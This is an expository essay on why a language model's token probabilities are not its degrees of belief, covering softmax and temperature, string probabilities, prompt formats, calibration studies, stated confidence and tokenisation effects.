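# Why a language model's token probabilities are not its degrees of belief

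## What a token probability is and what a credence is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for each piece that could come next, given everything written so far. The software around it draws one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way.

People also assign probabilities, but usually to claims. Someone who is 80% sure that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* has a degree of belief, or *credence*, of 0.8 in that claim. Researchers often want the same sort of number for a language model. But the model's probabilities belong to pieces of text, and getting from one of them, even one that looks relevant, to a credence in a claim about a film takes several steps, each of which can go wrong.

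### From text to token probabilities

A *token* is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model turns text into probabilities. The network converts each token of the input into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, which adjust each token's numbers based on the other tokens. Finally, it produces a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means that the token is more likely to come next.

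A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *k* has logit $x_k$ and the vocabulary holds *N* tokens, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the tokens in the same order. Dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Sure", with logits 3, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At *T* = 0.5 "Yes" rises to 0.98, and at *T* = 2 it falls to 0.63. The network is the same in all three cases, so a token probability means little without the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest the value that developers used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice, and the made-up numbers below assume it.

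In practice researchers mostly work with the logarithm of a token probability, its *logprob*. A probability of 0.84 has a logprob of about −0.17, and exponentiating the logprob gives 0.84 again. Commercial services have tended to show only part of the distribution. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the logprob of each token written and of up to five of the most likely alternatives. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) had to add a catch-all "other" token for the missing probability so that the total would be 1.

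Most answers run to more than one token. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the model might produce "David", and then, with "David" now part of its input, "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer, its *string probability*, is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

$$P(\text{David Fincher} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{David} \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{Fincher} \mid \text{question, David})$$

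If the two tokens have illustrative probabilities of 0.90 and 0.98, the string's probability is 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. Each further token adds another factor, so the product shrinks quickly. In an example from Keeling and Street, fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014. A tiny string probability may therefore mean only that the answer is long. These small products are also one reason for using logprobs. Adding the fifty logprobs gives −11.16, whereas multiplying many probabilities can produce a number too small for a computer to store.

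The product rule gives every string a probability, so one can think of the whole model as a probability distribution over strings. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this definition and warns that a high probability marks a string as typical, not as correct. Even an ungrammatical string gets a small, nonzero probability.

### Base models and post-trained models

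Which continuations count as typical depends on how developers trained the model, and they usually do it in stages. The first stage produces a *base model*, which learns only to predict text. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A perfect base model would give each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text in writing like the training data.

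Developers then train most models further, using examples of instructions with good responses and rewards for outputs that people prefer or that solve a problem. The result is a *post-trained model*. Wagner and Abend's *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that this changes the purpose of the probabilities. Each reward is for a single output, never for a distribution, so a model that only maximised reward would put all its probability on the best response. In practice, developers limit this by adding a penalty for departing from the distribution learned in pretraining.

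Their example is a biased coin. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that it lands heads 60% of the time, but that people writing about such coins mention heads 75% of the time, out of habit. A good base model completing "The coin landed on" should give "heads" a probability of 0.75, because that matches the text. A model rewarded for correct guesses should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Both models do what they were trained to do, but neither token probability equals the coin's 0.6 probability of heads.

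*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for a different reason. It holds that belief aims at truth, and that rewarding a model for truthful answers can give its internal states this aim, while training it only to predict text does not.

### Propositions and credences

A credence attaches to a *proposition*, which is roughly the claim a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* stipulates that propositions are the things that different people can all believe or doubt, and that are primarily true or false. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" express the same proposition in different words.

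Theories of credence mostly leave out wording. In the tutorial that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities must get the same credence. But philosophers dispute when two sentences express the same proposition. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, uses the case of Wanda Tinasky, the pseudonym on a series of letters to Californian newspapers in the 1980s. Many people now think a poet named Tom Hawkins wrote them. Imagine a scholar who, before comparing the texts, is 50% confident that Tinasky is Hawkins and certain that Tinasky is Tinasky. If Tinasky was Hawkins, and a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, then the two sentences express the same proposition, and the scholar has two different credences in it. Chalmers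 concludes that the objects of credence must be finer-grained than such propositions. "Yes" and "He did" don't raise this problem as replies to a question about Fincher, but anyone who sorts answers by meaning on a large scale will find pairs that do.

There is also an old disagreement about what a credence is. On one reading, it is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes their actions. On the other, it is a construct that an observer derives from the person's choices. If someone will pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the observer assigns them a credence of 0.8 as a summary of how they bet. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that this works in general. When a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), exactly one set of credences represents the person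 as maximising expected utility. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically favour the mental-state reading and economists the construct reading, and argues that the first is better for describing agents but that advice on how to choose requires the second.

The two readings can disagree about a person's credence. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse even a cheap bet on a claim they are very confident is true. The mental-state reading can still assign them a high credence, but a simple rule that infers credences from bets would wrongly assign a low one. A token probability doesn't obviously fit either reading. It is not a pattern in a model's choices among bets, and it would take an argument to show that it is, or measures, a state that functions as a belief.

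One standard for judging credences is *coherence*, which means agreement with the laws of probability. These laws require, for example, that the credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. Someone with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 breaks that law. If they pay $75 for a bet on the claim and $30 for a bet on its negation, and the bets each pay $100 if won, they lose $5 whatever happens.

*Calibration* is how closely a source's probabilities match how often its claims are true. Of the claims to which a calibrated source gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a source that gives 50% to every claim on a list where half the claims are true is perfectly calibrated, even though its probabilities don't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

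### The mismatch

A model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" might reply "Yes", "yes", "Sure" or "He did". These are four *surface forms* of one answer. Softmax treats "Yes" and "yes" as separate options, just as it treats "Yes" and "No", so any probability that goes to one is unavailable to the other. If the four replies get 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 (illustrative numbers again), the 0.60 for "Yes" depends partly on how strongly the model favors the affirmative answer and partly on how it tends to word and capitalize that answer.

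The same question can also be put to a model in different words. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are different inputs, and Keeling and Street note that models sometimes return different probabilities for such pairs. A credence in the proposition is supposed to be a single number, so inferring it from the model's many probabilities requires a rule, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle.

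Such a rule faces four problems. One is that a single token may be only part of an answer. The probability of "David" as a first token includes every answer that goes on to name David Lynch, so it can't be used as the probability of "David Fincher". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the full string, but these products tend to be smaller for longer answers.

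Another difference is that token probabilities apply to strings, while credences apply to what strings mean. Once replies can be longer than one token, infinitely many strings affirm that Fincher directed the film. Some replies don't fit neatly under any one answer. Wagner and Abend ask what to do with "probably heads", which is close to "heads" but not the same answer.

The probability may also depend on how the question is worded. If a number holds only for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", it describes the model's response to that exact wording, and there is no obvious reason to prefer that wording to its paraphrases.

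The last gap, between what a model says and what it believes, is of a different kind. More computation and better sorting can narrow the gaps over strings, meanings and wordings, but at best they give the probability that the model will say yes, however it says it and however someone asks. That is still a fact about what the model says, and what gets said differs systematically from what is true. Paik and colleagues, cited by Wagner and Abend, found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. It would be a mistake to conclude that the models are confident that bananas are green. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a test case with three possible states, Bull, Bear and Crisis, which had starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After some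 evidence, the language model's probabilities went almost entirely to Bear, while a separate calculation from the rules that had generated the evidence favoured Bull. A single case shows only that such a mismatch can happen.

### What researchers take the numbers to show

The distinction matters mainly because evaluators, the researchers who test what models can do, use token probabilities to judge how confident a model is. Keeling and Street sort the common methods for judging confidence into three groups. First, an evaluator can ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the reply, such as "75%", at face value. This is a *stated probability*. Second, the evaluator can ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If 95 replies are "David Fincher", that suggests a credence of about 0.95, while 40, with the rest split between Quentin Tarantino and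 Sofia Coppola, suggest about 0.4. Third, the evaluator can enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True".

Counting a model's replies is similar to reading off its probabilities, because with plain random sampling the share of each reply converges on the model's own output probability for it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classifies a stated probability as a separate channel. If a model states "75%", that answer is a string, and the model's probability of producing that string need not be near 0.75.

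Keeling and Street argue that researchers who report a model's "confidence" generally mean it literally. The reports look like descriptions of fact, and researchers back them with measurements, which would be odd if there were nothing to measure. The obvious non-literal readings also don't fit how researchers use the word. "Confidence" might be shorthand for token probabilities, but then it should apply only to claims about which token follows which, and researchers apply it to claims about the world in general. Or it might mean a useful number that engineers extract from a model to tell users how far to trust an answer, without implying that the model is confident of anything.

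That engineering reading is the more plausible of the two. Keeling and Street reply to it by pointing out that researchers often say they are aiming for honesty. Kadavath and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted systems able to "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence". In the same year, Lin and colleagues warned that a model could achieve calibration just by imitating a calibrated person, and could still be dishonest in a way. The warning makes sense only if having a degree of confidence differs from displaying one. Ye and colleagues compared models to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty, which suggests that they meant the kind of confidence people have.

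This is good evidence about the researchers quoted, but the passages come from a handful of papers, not a survey, and Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may speak loosely. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) looks like a more recent example. It averages the logprobs of nearly all the tokens that a model wrote in each test environment and calls the result "token-level confidence", which reads naturally as shorthand for how concentrated the token distributions were. The literal reading is best supported in work on honesty, where a mistaken number also does the most harm.

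Suppose a model's stated confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 90%. The probability of "Yes" is 0.60, the illustrative figure from before, but the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "Sure" and "He did" add up to 0.90, which matches the stated confidence. An evaluator who checked only "Yes" could wrongly conclude that the model was overstating its confidence, because they would have counted one of four ways of giving the same answer.

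## Choosing the question to read a probability from

To get a model's probability that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, an evaluator must first write a prompt. Evaluators commonly ask the model to do one of five things: complete a statement, answer an open question, answer a yes-or-no question, mark a given answer true or false, or state a probability. Even an ideal model would give different probabilities for these five prompts.

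"Ideal" can also mean two things. An ideal text predictor is a perfect base model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in writing like its training data. An ideal answerer always gives the reply most likely to be right, which is closer to the aim of later training.

| Prompt | Number the evaluator reads | From an ideal text predictor | From an ideal answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The director of Fight Club is" | Probability of "David Fincher" | Share of texts that continue this way | 1 if Fincher is its best answer, otherwise 0 |
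| "Who directed Fight Club?" | Probability of "David Fincher" | Share of written replies that give this name | 1 if Fincher is its best answer, otherwise 0 |
| "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" | Probability of "Yes" | Share of written replies that say yes | 1 if yes is more likely right than no, otherwise 0 |
| "Proposed answer: David Fincher. True or false?" | Probability of "True" | Share of writers who mark such an answer true | 1 if true is more likely right than false, otherwise 0 |
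| "How probable is it that Fincher directed Fight Club?" | The number in the reply | A number that people tend to write here | Its best estimate of the probability |

Only the ideal answerer that states a probability produces a number that can serve directly as a credence.

### Completions, responses and events

The table uses Wagner and Abend's distinction between three probability distributions that researchers often treat as one. The *completion distribution* describes how often each continuation occurs in text. The *response distribution* describes how often a good answerer would give each reply. The *event distribution* describes how probable each outcome is in the world or, for something already settled like a film's director, how probable it is given the available evidence.

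A word's probability as a completion can differ from its probability as a response, even when the question is only about grammar. Suppose "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" 70% of the time in text. An ideal text predictor then gives "are" a probability of 0.70. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the correct reply is "are", and a good answerer gives it a probability near 1. Hu and Levy wrote in 2023 that a perfect model should give identical probabilities in the two cases, and they measured a gap. Wagner and Abend reply that the gap doesn't indicate a defect, because predicting a word and answering a question about it are different tasks.

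Inferring the probability of an event from the probability of text takes further assumptions. Wagner and Abend model each text as the work of a writer with beliefs and aims. In the example of the biased coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, suppose the writer saw the toss and always reports it faithfully. Then 60% of reports mention heads, and an ideal text predictor gives "heads" a probability of 0.60, as the evaluator hoped. But real writers lie, misperceive things and leave out what seems obvious. Such omissions probably explain the green bananas example.

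A writer who didn't see the toss has to guess. The text will match the coin only if this writer believes that the chance of heads is 0.6 and also guesses heads 60% of the time. But a writer who has this accurate belief and wants to be right will always guess heads, because that is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time.

A body of text will contain a mixture of guessing strategies. Suppose half the writers always guess heads and the other half guess heads with probability 0.6, matching the coin's odds. Heads then appears in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 of the guesses. An evaluator who reads 0.80 off the model can't recover 0.6 without knowing the mixture, and nobody knows it for ordinary training data.

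Asking for the probability itself removes this conflict between being accurate and revealing a belief. Wagner and Abend call this approach second-order prediction. A writer who thinks the chance of heads is 0.6 gives the most accurate reply by writing "0.6". Developers can reward the same behaviour in a model by setting a penalty of (1 − *s*)² after heads and *s*² after tails, where *s* is the number the model states. The expected penalty is then 0.6(1 − *s*)² + 0.4*s*², which is 0.40 at *s* = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.24 at *s* = 0.6. A model that had learned this perfectly would state its credence in the text by writing "0.6" with a token probability of 1, and that token probability would carry no information about the coin.

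The abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls this "the only theoretically sound method", which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. The coin example shows that token probabilities need not match the probabilities of events, but Wagner and Abend's own case of the faithful reporter shows that they sometimes should. Whether an evaluator can use token probabilities therefore depends on whether they can build a prompt that resembles that case.

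### The true-or-false prompt

An influential attempt dates from 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, wrote out a question such as who was the first president of the United States, added a proposed answer, and offered two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They then read off the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). Showing the options was important. Without them, the authors expected the probability to spread over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and they would not have expected calibration. (With two fixed options, an evaluator can also divide by their total to remove stray probability.)

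The test of the prompt used multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, and each correct answer was paired with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model, a base model with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It did worse at judging its own answers. P(True) typically stayed close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but calibration became reasonable with 20. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped on tasks with short answers.

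Wagner and Abend's framework offers an explanation for the worked examples, though they list Kadavath and colleagues among those who mistake output probabilities for confidence. A prompt containing 20 correctly marked answers looks as if a faithful reporter wrote it. A text predictor that can't tell whether the next answer is right does best by dividing its probability between the two marks. So for a base model given suitable examples, the probability of "True" can be a fair estimate of the chance that an answer is true. There is separate evidence that base models are calibrated when an evaluator adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning.

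Post-trained models are harder to defend in this way. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained further on human preferences and found it very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Suppose a model gives "True" 0.98 and "False" 0.02, so the odds are 49 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 changes them to 49 to the power of 1/2.5, or about 4.7 to 1, which lowers the probability of "True" to 0.83. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, the extra training had mostly exaggerated the differences between options in that model. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

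### Overconfidence or a category error?

Many studies have found that post-trained models give their answers probabilities higher than the rate at which those answers are correct. Wagner and Abend call the usual diagnosis of overconfidence a category error, because training on rewards should concentrate probability on the best guess, even when that guess is weak.

The question "When was Mark Bils born?" comes from work by Yona and colleagues. One model answers "March 22, 1958," and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Yona and colleagues compared how decisively a model worded its answers with how probable those answers were, and counted a hedge on a highly probable answer as unnecessary. But if March 22 is the best guess available to both models, both should give it every time, so the hedge can be appropriate even when the date has a probability near 1.

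This is a good objection to treating a high response probability as evidence of high confidence. Wagner and Abend's use of the overconfidence findings as empirical support for their framework is less convincing. A model that overestimated its own knowledge would also put too much probability on its answers, so the findings fit both accounts. An engineer can measure the gap between probability and accuracy, and correct for it by adjusting the temperature, without assuming that training was supposed to close it. Token probabilities can help detect errors even if they aren't credences.

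A better test would use questions where the correct probability is known, so that nobody has to guess what the model ought to believe.

### Marbles, coins and dice

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, wrote thousands of such questions. In one, a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles, Tommy takes one without looking, and the model has to fill in its colour. The correct probability for "red" is 99/197, or 50.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

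The full set had 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 similar word problems, such as which species of tree lightning struck, and 4,500 problems about picking a whole number from a range. The researchers tested eight open models before and after instruction training, along with four OpenAI models. For each colour, they added up the probabilities of spellings such as "red" and "Red", with and without a leading space. The base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours in the marble problems, so their numbers were hard to interpret. Most of the trained models put far more on the two colours, and the newer OpenAI models put nearly all of it there, but they divided it badly between the two.

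A crude rule came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models did. Lovering and colleagues scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30, while a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour, whatever the counts, scored 0.15. GPT-4o scored 0.40, only a little better than a rule that puts all the probability on the more numerous colour, which scored 0.47 on average.

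Wagner and Abend would predict part of this. With 99 red marbles and 98 blue ones, "red" is the best guess, so GPT-4o came close to the ideal answerer in the table. But their account fits less well with two other details. The prompts for the instruction-trained models asked for probabilities that matched the numbers, not just a best guess, and some models followed the order of the colours instead of the counts. When a prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, even when there were more white marbles and "white" was the better guess. The probabilities reflect both concentration on a favourite answer and bias about which answer becomes the favourite.

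*Certain but not Probable?* tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten more familiar requests, such as to flip a coin, roll a die or pick a card, with instructions to reply only with the result. Each request had a plain version and one that specified the distribution, for instance by asking for a *fair* coin, and each model answered each version five times. Both models returned "heads" for every coin flip, with a probability of at least 0.998, and "4" for every die roll. GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. The correct probability is 0.17. Specifying the distribution didn't reliably help. When the prompt asked DeepSeek to pick a card at random, the average probability of its chosen card rose from 0.6 to 0.994, and the card was always the seven of hearts.

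In follow-up conversations, both models could give the correct distributions. This is the most direct support for asking for probabilities in words, since the same model that gives "heads" a probability near 1 can also give the chance as one half when asked. But the experiment was small, and the conversations were informal illustrations. Accuracy also doesn't explain the results. A guess of 4 is no better than a guess of 2, so the preference for 4 must have another source, such as patterns in the training text.

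Actual models also fall short of the ideal on plain completions. *Cloze* studies measure how people continue a sentence by asking them for the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that language models gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people supplied. Wagner and Abend's distinction may explain some of that gap if it applies to people too. A person asked for one word may well give their best guess, which would make the human answers more concentrated than ordinary text.

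### How good are stated probabilities?

Asking the model for a number avoids the problem with guesses, but the reply is still text that the model generates token by token. Suppose an evaluator repeatedly asks a model how probable it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model writes "90%" in 50% of replies, "80%" in 30% and "95%" in 20% (illustrative figures). The evaluator could report the most common number, 90%, or the average, 88%. Either choice is a small bridge principle. The numbers the model writes for different directors also need not add up to 100%, whereas softmax guarantees that the probabilities of possible next tokens do.

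The scale on which a model is asked to state its confidence also affects its reply. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested ranges from 0–5 to 0–100, and unusual ones such as 40–100. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, replies from GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick bunched at round numbers, and changing the scale changed the pattern. A reply of "90%" may therefore be a rounded version of any of several different estimates.

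A more serious problem is that the number can depend on things unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers to trivia questions and had them write only the probability that each answer was correct. When an answer had several accepted spellings, using the dataset's main spelling instead of the first listed alternative raised stated confidence by 0.11 on average. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 0.06, and the wrong answer got the higher number in 22% of these right-wrong pairs. On questions they had got wrong, the models rated their own wrong answer 0.04 higher than another model's. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate right answers from wrong ones better.

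Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated probabilities are better calibrated than its token probabilities. Wagner and Abend cite Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that they were, but others have found the reverse. Kim and Kang show one way such studies can end up disagreeing. They held each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token score (the geometric mean of its token probabilities) after the bare question and again after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the fuller prompt.

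The likely reason is that a bare question prompts a full sentence, so the model is unlikely to begin with a two-word answer. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess produced most of the change. The prompt also affected which answers scored highest. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the token score ranked the right one higher 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the fuller prompt. Stated confidence did so 70% of the time. The method that looked better clearly changed with the prompt in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Evaluators who report that one method is better should therefore give the exact prompt, since another prompt might have reversed the result.

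Another worry is that the model has learned how people talk about confidence instead of how often it is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes roughly this objection. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports earlier evidence consistent with it: phrases such as "I'm sure" in a prompt changed accuracy considerably, and the confidence that models expressed seemed to imitate the language of their training data.

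*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looked for the source of the numbers more directly. For each reply, the researchers retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the expression of confidence, then compared how much each set had influenced the stated number. If a model's confidence in Fincher comes from what it has read about *Fight Club*, the examples about the film should have more influence. Larger models were no more likely than smaller ones to be influenced more by the examples that resembled the question and answer, so scale alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

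Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they argue that this is a shortcoming of current models that better knowledge and reasoning can reduce, whereas a guesser that has learned to say "heads" every time is already doing its job perfectly. They are right that the stated probability is the number meant to estimate the chance of the event. But a penalty like the one for the coin rewards any process that produces good numbers, including skilful imitation of a calibrated speaker, so success at the task would not show that the numbers express anything the model believes.

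If the question asks for words instead of numbers, the reader has to convert a reply such as "very likely" or "possible" into a probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven such expressions, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people place that word near 0 and others near 50.

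The researchers also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano, missed by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the 25-point average miss from answering 50 every time.

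These words were rated on their own, and putting them in a sentence can make the conversion to a number less reliable. Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models assign a higher number to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. So if a model replies that it is "possible" that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the evaluator could record 37, the human average for that word, or 51, the models' average. A model asked to convert the whole sentence might give a third number, which partly reflects whether it treats the claim about Fincher as true.

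## Computing the probability of one written answer

Suppose an evaluator asks "Who directed Fight Club?" and wants the probability that the model replies "David Fincher". If the model gives "David" a probability of 0.80, and gives "Fincher" 0.95 once "David" is in place, the string probability is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all the others about film directors below.)

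Now suppose the model is asked about another film and its answer is a name that takes four tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.90, the string probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The tokens of the longer name are slightly more probable on average, but there are more of them to multiply.

The lower figure is correct as a string probability, since the model would write that name in about 66% of its replies. But it can mislead as a measure of confidence, because each extra token is another point where the reply can vary, and some variations, such as a middle initial or an alternative spelling, have nothing to do with who directed the film.

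0.76 is the probability that the reply *begins* with "David Fincher", so it also counts replies such as "David Fincher directed it" and "David Fincher? No, it was someone else". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a string's probability with one more factor, the probability that the text ends there. If the model stops after the name 60% of the time, the exact reply "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.76 × 0.60, or about 0.46. An evaluator can use either number, but should use the same kind for every answer in a comparison.

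A low probability for a written answer can have several causes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) splits the probability of a correct multiple-choice answer into three factors: the probability that the reply is one of the options, the probability that it is the correct option rather than another, and the probability of this particular wording. A probability of 0.76 might be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.89, and only the 0.90 concerns which answer is right. The paper compares 49 released models from two collections built to study the effects of tokenisation. In all 16 combinations of model collection, benchmark and scoring method, most of the difference between models came from how readily they gave one of the options, not from how strongly they favoured the correct one. A model that gives the correct written answer a lower probability may therefore be no less confident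 that the answer is correct.

### Correcting for length

A common remedy for the length problem is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the same as averaging the logprobs and then exponentiating. "David Fincher" gets the square root of 0.76, or 0.87. The four-token name gets the fourth root of 0.66, or 0.90, so it now scores higher.

But the result is no longer a probability. Suppose "Quentin Tarantino" takes four tokens and has a string probability of 0.05 as a reply to the *Fight Club* question. Its geometric mean is 0.47. Added to Fincher's 0.87, that makes 1.34, although a single reply can't be both names. Dividing both scores by 1.34 would make them add up to 1, but their ratio would still be wrong. The model is 15 times as likely to write "David Fincher" as "Quentin Tarantino", while Fincher's averaged score is less than twice Tarantino's. Averaged scores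 may still be good for ranking answers, but they don't measure how often the model would give them.

The average logprob per token also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models may split the same name differently, which is why *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) warns against comparing their token-level probabilities directly. Some evaluators instead divide the total logprob by the number of characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

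Schaeffer and Koyejo show that scoring per byte doesn't make the comparison neutral. They consider untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. A neutral measure should score these models equally, since none of them has learned anything. Yet on English web text, the per-byte score was best for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A model with a bigger vocabulary needs fewer tokens to write a text but spreads the probability over more options at each step, and the two effects don't cancel. They also prove that, in general, no measure can simultaneously score all untrained models equally, give equal scores to models that make the same predictions, and give the best score only to the true distribution.

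Answer length can strongly bias string probability. In the same untrained models, with 50,000 equally probable tokens, any two-token answer is 50,000 times as probable as any three-token answer. An evaluator who picks the answer with the highest string probability would always pick the one with the fewest tokens, and that choice would not reflect any knowledge.

### One string, many tokenisations

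More than one sequence of tokens can also spell "David Fincher". Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. This method splits a text into bytes, then merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules learned from the most frequent pairs in a body of text. The tokeniser therefore always turns the same text into the same tokens, but a model can generate an unusual sequence that spells the same text.

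*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. With a vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab", there are four ways to write "cab": as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or as three single letters. The standard computation scores only the default tokenisation, so if the four have illustrative probabilities of 0.70, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, it gives 0.70, although the probability of the string is 0.74.

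Longer texts have too many tokenisations to add up the probability of every one. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 2 model allows more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their paper's abstract into tokens. They also proved that computing the exact sum is at least as hard as a notoriously difficult class of counting problems. Researchers instead estimate the sum by sampling tokenisations and weighting each one to correct for how often the sampling method picks it.

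Most estimates suggest that using only the default tokenisation is good enough. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that summing over all tokenisations is more principled. Chirkova and colleagues report that in Cao and Rimell's tests, the sum made a negligible difference on text like the training data and improved a standard measure of fit by 0.9% to 1.9% on other text, such as scientific papers. In Chirkova and colleagues' own tests of GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, counting the other tokenisations usually changed the logarithm of a text's probability by less than 0.5%. The largest changes, up to 2%, were on transcribed speeches.

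These are percentages of a logarithm, so their effect on the probability depends on the length of the text. A 2% change in the logarithm would raise a probability of 0.76 only to 0.764. But on Wikipedia articles the gap was 0.005 bits per character, which adds up to 5 bits over 1,000 characters and multiplies the probability by 32.

Individual words can also differ greatly from the average. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, Chirkova and colleagues estimated that the default tokenisation had over 99.9% of the probability for 90% of words, but less than half for 0.7% of them, such as "temnospondyls". For the name "Tomasz", it had between 90% and 99%. Geh and colleagues found a far more extreme case, "Hypnopaturist", where the default had only 0.04% of the word's probability and another tokenisation had 99.5%. Scoring only the default would give a probability about 2,500 times too small. Unusual names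 are therefore worth checking, as are other languages, since the gap for BLOOM was 0.1% in French but 1.3% in Basque. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports a related difference between languages in how models handle *inputs* with unusual tokenisations.

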